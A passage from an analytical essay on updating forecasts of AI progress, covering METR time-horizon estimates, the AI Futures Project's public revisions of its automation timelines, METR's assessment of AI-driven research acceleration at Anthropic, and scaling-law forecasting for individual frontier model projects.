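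METR's researchers disagreed because their curve uses every attempt at every task, hard or easy, so its 80% point should be closer to the marginal horizon. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave a typical horizon of 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. The post's author conceded that METR's method didn't measure the typical horizon but held that it didn't really measure the marginal one either. A statistician who works with METR had meanwhile built another Bayesian model, which also used the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models.

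Two competent Bayesian analyses of much the same data disagreed by more than a factor of ten. The statistician suspected that the disagreement came from tasks whose human times were only estimates. The reanalysis treats every human time as exact, so a bad estimate makes a task look unusually hard or easy. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. For tasks without timings, errors of that size would explain almost half the variance in difficulty that the reanalysis found. For a task with three timed attempts, error in the human time would explain less than a tenth. The statistician is probably right, but these errors may not account for the whole disagreement.

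The dispute matters less for dates. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the forecast date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success by about 20 months on the steady curve and 10 months on the accelerating one, while changing the curve moves that date by around three years.

Later work supports the finding that the time horizons are less certain than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check couldn't rule out that METR had recruited stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which would also affect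 the doubling time.

### What happened in 2026

The reanalysis covers AI models released up to December 2025, so later results can test it. In METR's next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public AI models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

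A rough comparison starts from the 5.3-hour time horizon that METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and applies a year of growth. The steady curve had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The figures below for the accelerating curve come from a quadratic drawn through that starting point and the average crossing dates in the earlier table, counting a month as 720 hours.

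| | Steady curve | Accelerating curve | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4.3 months | 3.4 months | 3.6 months |
| Longest horizon | 37 hours | 48 hours | 27 hours |

The accelerating curve fits the pace better and the steady curve fits the level better, but neither result is decisive. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. That uncertainty alone widens the steady forecast to a range of 20 to 84 hours and the accelerating forecast to a range of 26 to 109 hours, and METR's figure of 27 hours falls within both.

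METR had also changed the tasks, adding much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR last revised its tasks, in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. That drop is larger than the difference between 4.3 and 3.6 months, which is about a sixth. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether growth accelerated in 2026 or METR picked tasks on which it looks faster.

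The new results count heavily against the old seven-month doubling time, which would have given a horizon of about 17 hours, and they also count against an early slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at ten times a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of computing budgets. Ten times a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November, so the slowdown hadn't begun. The S-shaped curve looks less likely for the same reason, although 27 hours is still well short of one month, a horizon the curve almost never reaches. At the current pace, AI models would reach one month in about April 2028.

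#### Other measures of the same year

A forecaster could avoid METR's change of tasks by using the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group. The index also uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks, but its scale isn't tied to human time. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2, a new Anthropic model, had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of growth. One model ahead of a trend is weak evidence that the trend has changed, for the same reason that one noisy reading should barely change a Kalman filter's estimate.

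The index's earlier trend agrees well with the steady curve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique, gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so fourteen points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. This support is only partly independent, because the rule is based on the AI models in METR's own data.

The evidence of acceleration is stronger for one company, Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's internal version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the critique, however, much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which would make it weak evidence of how fast the frontier itself moves.

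Faster growth may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where companies can train AI by trial and error because computers can check the answers. AI models did worse on METR's November tests of judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, Newsroom America reports.

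OpenAI's internal results suggest a shorter time horizon and slower growth on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of those ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. This estimate is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks. It may also understate growth, because researchers who see their agents improve will probably give them harder work. Still, forecasters predicting progress on real research should put less weight on the 27-hour figure than the precision of METR's method might suggest.

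### Predicting a benchmark from a few answers

Updating is much easier to test when the same kind of forecast is made hundreds of times. In a 2026 competition, entrants had to predict whether an AI system would succeed on questions from a benchmark after seeing its results on at most 31 others. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that used a beta prior worth only two observations. If the prior mean is 50% and the system succeeds on the first three questions, the forecast for any other question rises to 80%. With a prior worth 32 observations, it would rise only to 54%.

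Ergun and colleagues tested this on 79 system-benchmark pairs, using eight random splits of the questions for each pair. This gave 632 runs for tracking how the forecast improved.

| Answers revealed | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 0.187 |
| 15 | 0.178 |
| 31 | 0.174 |

Before any answers, the forecast was slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. Seven answers produced more than four fifths of the total improvement. The competition's summary score is a weighted average across the six stages, and the method scored 0.200 on it in these tests and 0.188 in its single official run.

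They also tested how much the prior mattered by replaying the same answers with different priors. A weight of two scored best of the five they tried. Weights of one half and eight were a little worse, at 0.208 and 0.209, and a weight of 32 scored 0.229. Calculating the prior's mean from about 17.7 million public results did not help. Starting every forecast at 50% scored 0.1996, against 0.2003 for the calculated means. For more than half the pairings, the method had too little data on the particular AI system and used a general average instead, which was almost exactly 50%. Starting at 10% was worse, scoring 0.242, although those forecasts had nearly caught up after 31 answers.

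Ergun and colleagues developed the method on the same 79 pairings, so the 0.200 is probably slightly better than the method would achieve on new ones. They also didn't check whether the method's uncertainty ranges were calibrated. But they could choose the prior's weight by trying several and keeping the best, which nobody can do for the prior over growth curves. Their revealed answers were also a random sample of the benchmark they were predicting, whereas the years up to 2025 aren't a random sample of the years up to 2032. If growth changes after the data end, no weight on the prior will correct for it.

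## AI forecasting models revised in public

When AI progress differs from a model's forecast, the forecaster can change the estimates fed into the model, rebuild the model, or doubt the new data. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has made these choices in public since April 2025, when it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In December 2025 the group pushed its forecast dates back, and in April, August and November 2026 it brought them forward. The November revision followed an estimate that was very improbable under the group's own model.

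### How the model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI research. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Companies increase effective compute by buying more chips and finding better methods. As AI improves, it does more of the research, so further improvements come sooner.

A simulated company first automates its programming. It has an Automated Coder once it would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. AI then gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. The company has a Superhuman AI Researcher once it would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. After that, AI improves itself, and progress may speed up sharply or stall until the company gets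 more computing power.

Each author gives a probability distribution for every parameter. The program draws a value from each distribution, simulates the resulting path of AI progress, and repeats this many times. The forecast is the spread of arrival dates across these paths. Only some of the parameters rest on data, and the authors describe the others as intuitive guesses. The authors then adjust the result by judgment. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's parameters gave a median arrival date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

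The model also needs an anchor, something measurable today that shows how far away the Automated Coder is. The first was METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added two alternatives, AI company revenue and coding speed-up, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The authors prefer the speed-up. In their simplest version, the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

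months to Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

D is the doubling time in months, U_now is the current speed-up and U_AC is the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, used medians of 5 months for D, 2 for U_now and 20 for U_AC. Those values require 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

The current speed-up is hard to measure, and Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 was a compromise between weak sources. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, and the upper figure would push the date back to May 2029. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey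 for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

### The revisions

The table shows the median forecasts of the two authors with the longest record. The first three rows are for the Automated Coder or the slightly stronger "superhuman coder" that preceded it, and the last row is for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main stated cause | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
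| December 2025 | 2027 to 2029 | 2030 to mid-2032 | AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding | Mostly model structure |
| April 2026 | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon; an impressive new model | Data and parameters |
| August 2026 | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | Mid-2030 to January 2030 | New anchors; time needed to retrain AI with better methods | Structure, parameters and data |
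| November 2026 | End of 2028 to 2027 | About 2030 to 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | Mostly data |

The December revision moved the project's median for full coding automation three to five years later, and the project attributed more of this change to better modeling than to new data. Bayes' rule can't produce such a revision, because it only shifts probability between possibilities that the model already contains. Rebuilding a model can be reasonable, but the size of the resulting shift doesn't measure what happened in the world that year.

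In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons for moving its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo had cut his median estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple extrapolation can show how much each change mattered. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 1.2 hours, and a working year has roughly 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three working years would take 12.3 more doublings, so the faster doubling time brings the forecast forward by about 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year brings it forward another six months. The full model gives earlier dates because it lets growth accelerate. The change in doubling time had the larger effect and better support,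 but some of that support came from METR's new set of tasks, which had shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth, so the forecast moved partly because METR had changed its test.

#### Three anchors that agreed

By August, the authors shared a model and most of their evidence but still disagreed widely about the Automated Coder.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
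| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead had widened his distribution because the model seemed overconfident to him. He lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because estimates based on the time horizon, the coding speed-up and revenue all gave him similar dates.

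This agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters for all three anchors himself, and each anchor fed into the same simulation of how AI speeds up research. If that simulation was wrong, all three dates would be wrong. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results first.

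### Grading AI 2027

The group also checks its forecasts by grading the scenario *AI 2027*. It estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then adjusts the remaining dates to match. An event that the scenario placed 21 months after publication would happen after 28 months at 75% of the predicted pace and after 35 months at 60%.

In April 2026, the group estimated that the actual pace was roughly 65% of the scenario's, and in August it revised the estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, somewhat before Kokotajlo's median, so he moved his forecast a month earlier.

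The overall grade of 65% averaged very different results. Revenue was at 80% of its predicted level, but the speed-up in AI research was at only 17%, by the group's own estimate. Benchmark scores and data center construction raised the average. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, so part of the shortfall came from a starting figure that was too high. The August grade was higher, but the group had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the increase doesn't show that progress sped up between April and August.

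Some parts of the scenario are hard to express as a pace. For example, in the scenario the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

A grade below 100% doesn't mean that the authors' original forecasts were too early, because *AI 2027* described a faster future than their medians, though its timeline was close to what most of them considered the most likely single date. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out. A forecaster would have to grade his full probability distribution to learn whether his prior was good, and that hasn't been possible yet.

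### METR's estimate

The December revision had lowered the model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. Soon afterward, one of the authors commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that he was eager for real-world data on this speed-up to compare with the model's predictions. METR provided an estimate in November 2026.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 key employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

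The main published evidence was the 1.9-fold faster growth of Anthropic's internal capabilities index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, according to its assessment, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Staff interviews and surveys also fit a doubling, although METR found them hard to interpret. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

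METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez wrote that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it had lasted so long.

METR also listed reasons it might be wrong, given in a German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. For example, Anthropic's growth may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. If its normal pace was 20% faster than the pace METR used for comparison, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The index also favors tasks with checkable answers, on which AI has been improving especially quickly. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had sometimes understated practical gains. Most of the METR staff on the project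 accepted the estimate of a doubling, but the team still disagreed.

### Keeping only the paths that match

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures imply a similar speedup (2^0.8 = 1.74) if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, but only 1.4 times if it accounts for half.

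A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress is a larger effect than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because more productive researchers would still have to share limited computing power for experiments. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The authors estimated that the speed-up was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although it had been far behind when they graded the scenario earlier in the year.

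The authors left the model's structure and parameter distributions unchanged and updated it by keeping only the simulated paths that matched METR's estimate. This is the simplest form of simulation-based inference. They compared the result with several extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated paths with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
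| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The simulation gave the earliest date partly because it lets AI accelerate its own development further. The matching paths also tended to have better research taste. In the median case, AI matched a median human researcher by September 2026.

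Other evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. In early results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgment on tasks with verifiable answers. But AI models did poorly on METR's November tests of judgment. If AI's research taste is still below that of a median researcher, many of the paths that reached 1.7 did so for the wrong reason, and their arrival dates are probably too early.

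Also requiring the simulated paths to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the forecast later, even though going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is very fast. Most of the paths that reached 1.7 by November had risen even faster than that, and the May requirement removed the steepest of them. A second reading can therefore correct some of the error from matching only one, and here it moved the forecast in the opposite direction from the first.

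### Allowing for error in the reading

The result also depends on how closely a path had to match 1.7. Requiring an exact match would treat METR's estimate as free of error.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 70% to a speed-up of 1.1, 26% to 1.35 and 4% to 1.7, and a measurement then gives 1.7. If the forecaster keeps only the cases that match the measurement exactly, the probability of 1.7 rises from 4% to 100%.

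Suppose the reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 in natural logarithms, so that about two thirds of readings fall within a factor of 1.22 of the truth. A reading of 1.7 is about twice as probable if the speed-up is 1.7 as if it is 1.35, and about eleven times as probable as if it is 1.1. Multiplying by the prior gives weights of 0.040, 0.134 and 0.066, so the probability of the fastest case is 0.040/0.240, or 17%.

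| Error in the reading | Speed-up of 1.1 | Speed-up of 1.35 | Speed-up of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 0.33 | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 56% | 17% |
| 0.1 | Under 1% | 31% | 69% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval, its error is about 0.33, not counting uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration. The fastest case would then have a probability of only 7%.

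The size of the error makes a large difference to the forecast. If the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is 10%, 35% and 90% in the three cases, the forecaster would start at 20%. An exact match would raise the forecast to 90%, an error of 0.2 would raise it to 37%, and an error of 0.33 would raise it to 25%.

A loose match can partly substitute for an explicit error. Taking 80% of METR's range on a logarithmic scale gives an AI speed-up of between 1.2 and 2.4. If the forecaster keeps every path in that range, the cases of 1.35 and 1.7 both remain, with probabilities of 87% and 13%.

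However, the 7% is probably too low for anyone who trusts METR, though nobody outside METR can say by how much. METR reached its figure of 2 by weighing the evidence against its earlier view that a large acceleration would be surprising. Someone who started at 1.2, gave the evidence equal weight and ended at 2 must have seen evidence that pointed to about 3.3 by itself. A skeptical forecaster who treats 2 as the raw reading would therefore be counting skepticism twice.

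### Bad parameters or a bad model

An improbable reading might mean that the reading, the parameters, or the model is wrong. Keeping only the matching paths assumes that some combination of the existing parameters is right, so it can't reveal that the model left something out. The few paths that match may also have extreme parameter values that would look implausible if examined separately.

Forecasters can allow for this by reserving some probability for unknown alternatives. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the model is broadly right. If a reading of at least 1.7 had a 4% chance under the model and, in the forecaster's view, a 30% chance otherwise, then seeing such a reading should lower the forecaster's confidence in the model to 55%.

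But the 4% was a forecast of the actual speed-up, and a noisy estimate can reach 1.7 even when the actual speed-up is lower. In the three-case example, with an error of 0.33, the chance of an estimate of at least 1.7 is about 15%, so confidence in the model should fall only to 82%. At 15%, a formal check for prior-data conflict would show little sign of a problem. The uncertainty that weakens the case for a date in early 2027 also makes METR's estimate weaker evidence against the model.

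Lifland and colleagues considered new parameters and changes to the model's structure, but described this work as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They based their overall forecasts on the matching paths, the simpler extrapolations and their own judgment. They all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. That seems wiser than adopting February 2027, but the extrapolations aren't independent checks, because several use Anthropic's data and two rely at least partly on its employees' reports of their own productivity.

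The model that the group had abandoned a year before the November estimate assumed more speed-up before full automation, which now looks closer to the truth. The November estimate does not vindicate that model, because it could have been right about the speed-up by luck, and the group had other reasons for replacing it.

Data from other companies would help more than another calculation using Anthropic's data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google contradict both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's time horizon, and that the gap is growing. These figures measure the length of real tasks that AI can complete, not the pace of research. Anthropic had not released comparably detailed data, so nobody could tell whether the companies differed or only the measures did.

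### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster.

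An outside forecaster therefore updates on the fact that METR reached this conclusion after seeing the evidence. The likelihood of that observation depends on how often METR would estimate a doubling if the real figure were, say, 1.3, and METR has no record of similar estimates from which to calculate this frequency. Its estimate is more credible because its team hadn't expected much acceleration and had far better access than anyone else outside the company, but METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

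Readers could still reinterpret the part that METR published. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of the capabilities index and found that the data also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Applying METR's 80% to that growth would give AI a speed-up of about 1.5. Two of the unreleased models on the graph seemed to be versions of models that Anthropic had released, so they may add little independent evidence.

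Forecasters can easily count this evidence more than once. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku model had already reported an acceleration of about 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding unreleased models to the same index. Someone who updated on the first figure should update on the second only as much as the added models justify.

Some of the surprise in November may also have come from slow updating. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that many forecasters were making up for earlier failures to update, since the AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. Augenblick and Rabin's test is meant to catch such predictable revisions. The acceleration may have been under way when the AI Futures Project made its August forecasts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models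 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, part of the forecasting model's error in August was about the state of AI at the time, which outsiders couldn't see.

### A smaller, informal revision

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, revised his forecast in 2026 without a formal model, raising his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. His odds rose from 0.18 to about 0.41, which implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. This means he treated the new evidence as roughly twice as probable if full automation was coming by that date as it would be otherwise.

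Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also identifies a specific mistake he had made. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about 4 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be around 20 times as long, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible. On typical tasks inside AI companies, it was a half to a third as long as on METR's.

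The November revision was larger. Lifland's August percentiles suggest he gave an Automated Coder perhaps a 15–20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the Superhuman AI Researcher normally comes later. Going from 15% to more than 50% requires a likelihood ratio of at least 5.7. METR's assessment could justify such a ratio for someone who trusts it, but the ratio is large for an estimate whose plausible range starts at 1.3.

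Greenblatt's method is less transparent than a simulation, because nobody can rerun it with different assumptions. But a reader can recover the likelihood ratio from two numbers and judge whether the evidence justifies it. That is harder with a simulation, where the ratio depends on thousands of paths and on the rule for matching them. The two forecasts also weren't independent, because in August Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time for the coding speed-up partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland.

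### Milestones that change

This record is hard to score because the authors have changed which milestone they forecast. *AI 2027* used the superhuman coder, the next three updates focused on the Automated Coder, and the November update focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher. Each change had a reason, but comparing the published medians directly mixes forecasts of different events. The starting point for a revision can also shift slightly. The December update gave Lifland's median for the Automated Coder as mid-2032, while the April update gave his previous median as early 2032.

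The authors also changed the conditions of their forecasts. Before August, they hadn't settled whether the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some of them assumed no slowdown. They then agreed to forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as was technically feasible. This makes it clearer what the model is forecasting, but it also makes the forecasts harder to score. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. If companies did so and the milestone came in 2029, the authors could reasonably say that their condition hadn't been met.

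A group that revises its forecasts can avoid most of these problems if it keeps publishing a probability for one unchanged event, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, alongside any new milestones. It would also need to say in advance who will judge whether the event has happened, since a company might have such an AI for months before anyone outside knew.

Even then, the first results will be weak evidence about the method. If no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio will be only 1.75 to 1 in favor of a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance of arriving by then over one who gave it 60%. The authors' forecasts would also all fail together, so they would count as roughly one observation.

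## Whether the method carries over to a single frontier AI project

A frontier AI project is one developer's effort to build and release a particular model, with a budget, fixed computing capacity, a schedule and a capability target. The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones that any company might reach first. A single project is in some ways easier to forecast, because it has a plan to compare progress against, and some early results correlate closely with the final ones.

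It is harder to say when a frontier AI project has finished or failed. Developers often build several releases from one trained model. If a model falls short of its target, the developer can train it for longer, release it under a name that suggests a smaller advance, or use the work in the next model, and outsiders may never learn that it fell short. The forecaster therefore has to write down at the start which event counts as finishing and which test defines the target.

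### Candidate reference classes

| Reference class | Cases | Likeness | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's earlier models | Perhaps five to ten | Closest, with similar staff and tools | Good inside the company, but outsiders rarely see the original plans |
| Data centers | Hundreds | Close for construction, none for training | Permits, power connections and satellite images, but few budgets |
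| Large software projects | Thousands | Moderate: changing requirements and late testing, but no single huge training run | Many recorded overruns, of uneven quality |
| Drug development | Thousands | Moderate: late tests decide whether the product works | Public trial registers that include failures |
| Manhattan and Apollo programs | Two | Similar urgency and expense, but one government customer | Detailed histories |

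The developer's earlier models are the natural starting point, but they are few and go out of date. If AI has doubled the pace of a company's research, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the time its older projects took is a poor guide to how long the next one will take.

Drug development has the best-documented failures, with roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaching the market. That rate doesn't transfer to AI, because an AI developer can nearly always release something, whereas a drug that fails its trials is worth little. The drug data are more useful as a warning that good early results often aren't confirmed by later tests.

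The Manhattan and Apollo programs are famous partly because they succeeded, so they provide no evidence of how often such efforts fail. Two cases are also too few to help set a schedule.

No reference class covers the whole project, so the forecaster will probably do best to base the construction forecast on past data centers and the training and testing forecast on earlier models. The two parts may share causes of delay, such as a chip shortage, in which case adding their durations as if they were independent would make the forecast too narrow.

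### What a forecaster can observe early

Outsiders can follow construction through satellite images and power connections. The developer also knows how many chips are working and how much text the model processes each day. Once training is running steadily, dividing the remaining text by the daily rate gives a good estimate of how many days are left, barring breakdowns.

Spending is less informative. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that most of the cost of developing a model comes from experiments rather than the final training run, so a developer that has spent half its budget may not have started the final run. Earned value management would require a budgeted value for the finished experiments, but nobody knows in advance how many experiments it will take to find a good design.

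During training, developers track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that developers can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training. If a 90-day run starts a year into an eighteen-month project, that estimate comes on day 30 of the run, thirteen months into the project. For an earlier estimate, the forecaster has to rely on smaller models.

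### Predicting loss from smaller runs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts the results of larger ones. The most common version gives the loss L of a model with p parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on d tokens (pieces of text):

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

The term ε is a floor that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × p × d. If the developer splits it optimally between parameters and data, the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute, with exponent ικ/(ι + κ). With ι and κ both at 0.3, the exponent is 0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 29%.

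The floor of a loss curve is hard to estimate from small runs. Suppose three pilot runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.49. A curve with a floor of 2.0 fits them exactly, and one with a floor of 1.8 fits them to within 0.01. At 10,000 units, the first curve predicts a loss of 2.24 and the second 2.20. On the first curve, closing that 2% gap would take 3.7 times as much compute.

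*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent also widens the forecast with each further multiple of compute. It recommends holding back the largest pilot runs and checking whether a curve fitted to the others predicts them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to several independent sets of 128 small runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out because their estimates of the floor varied widely.

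They also found that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear, and with 256 it was accurate. Searches of this size are feasible because one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters. A forecaster who receives a scaling forecast from a developer should still ask how thoroughly the developer tuned the small models.

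#### How good the forecasts have been

The best-known early example is OpenAI's GPT-4 report from 2023. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a programming test, by fitting a power law to smaller models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Some individual problems didn't follow the trend, and larger models sometimes did worse on them.

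Forecasts that a developer publishes before the run are stronger evidence. Marin, an open AI development project, registered a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which took 300 times less compute than the run. On the curve in the example above, a 0.2% error in the loss corresponds to about 13% more compute.

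Marin then registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with a different architecture, and the run finished with a lower loss (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The difference is a forecasting error, even though a lower loss is good for the model. Because the prediction was a single number rather than an interval, readers can't use it to judge whether an error of that size was surprising. Frontier developers have trained models with hundreds of times more compute than either run, so forecasts at that scale need their own tests.

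Retrospective forecasts depend on which curve researchers fit. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two curves to 221 smaller runs from an earlier study and predicted 23 larger ones, with average errors of 1.34% and 0.79%. The choice of curve mattered far more in a test that used only five pilot runs to predict the loss on the last word of a passage. A power law without a floor on the loss was off by 22%, while adding a floor cut the error to 6% on one set of models and 10% on another.

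### From loss to ability

The developer's target is usually an ability, and the link from loss to ability is much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the others it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse as the models improved. Changing the text used to measure the loss could change which training data looked better.

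Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got better results by predicting accuracy directly from compute. They modeled the accuracy Q of models trained with compute C as:

−log Q = A / C^α

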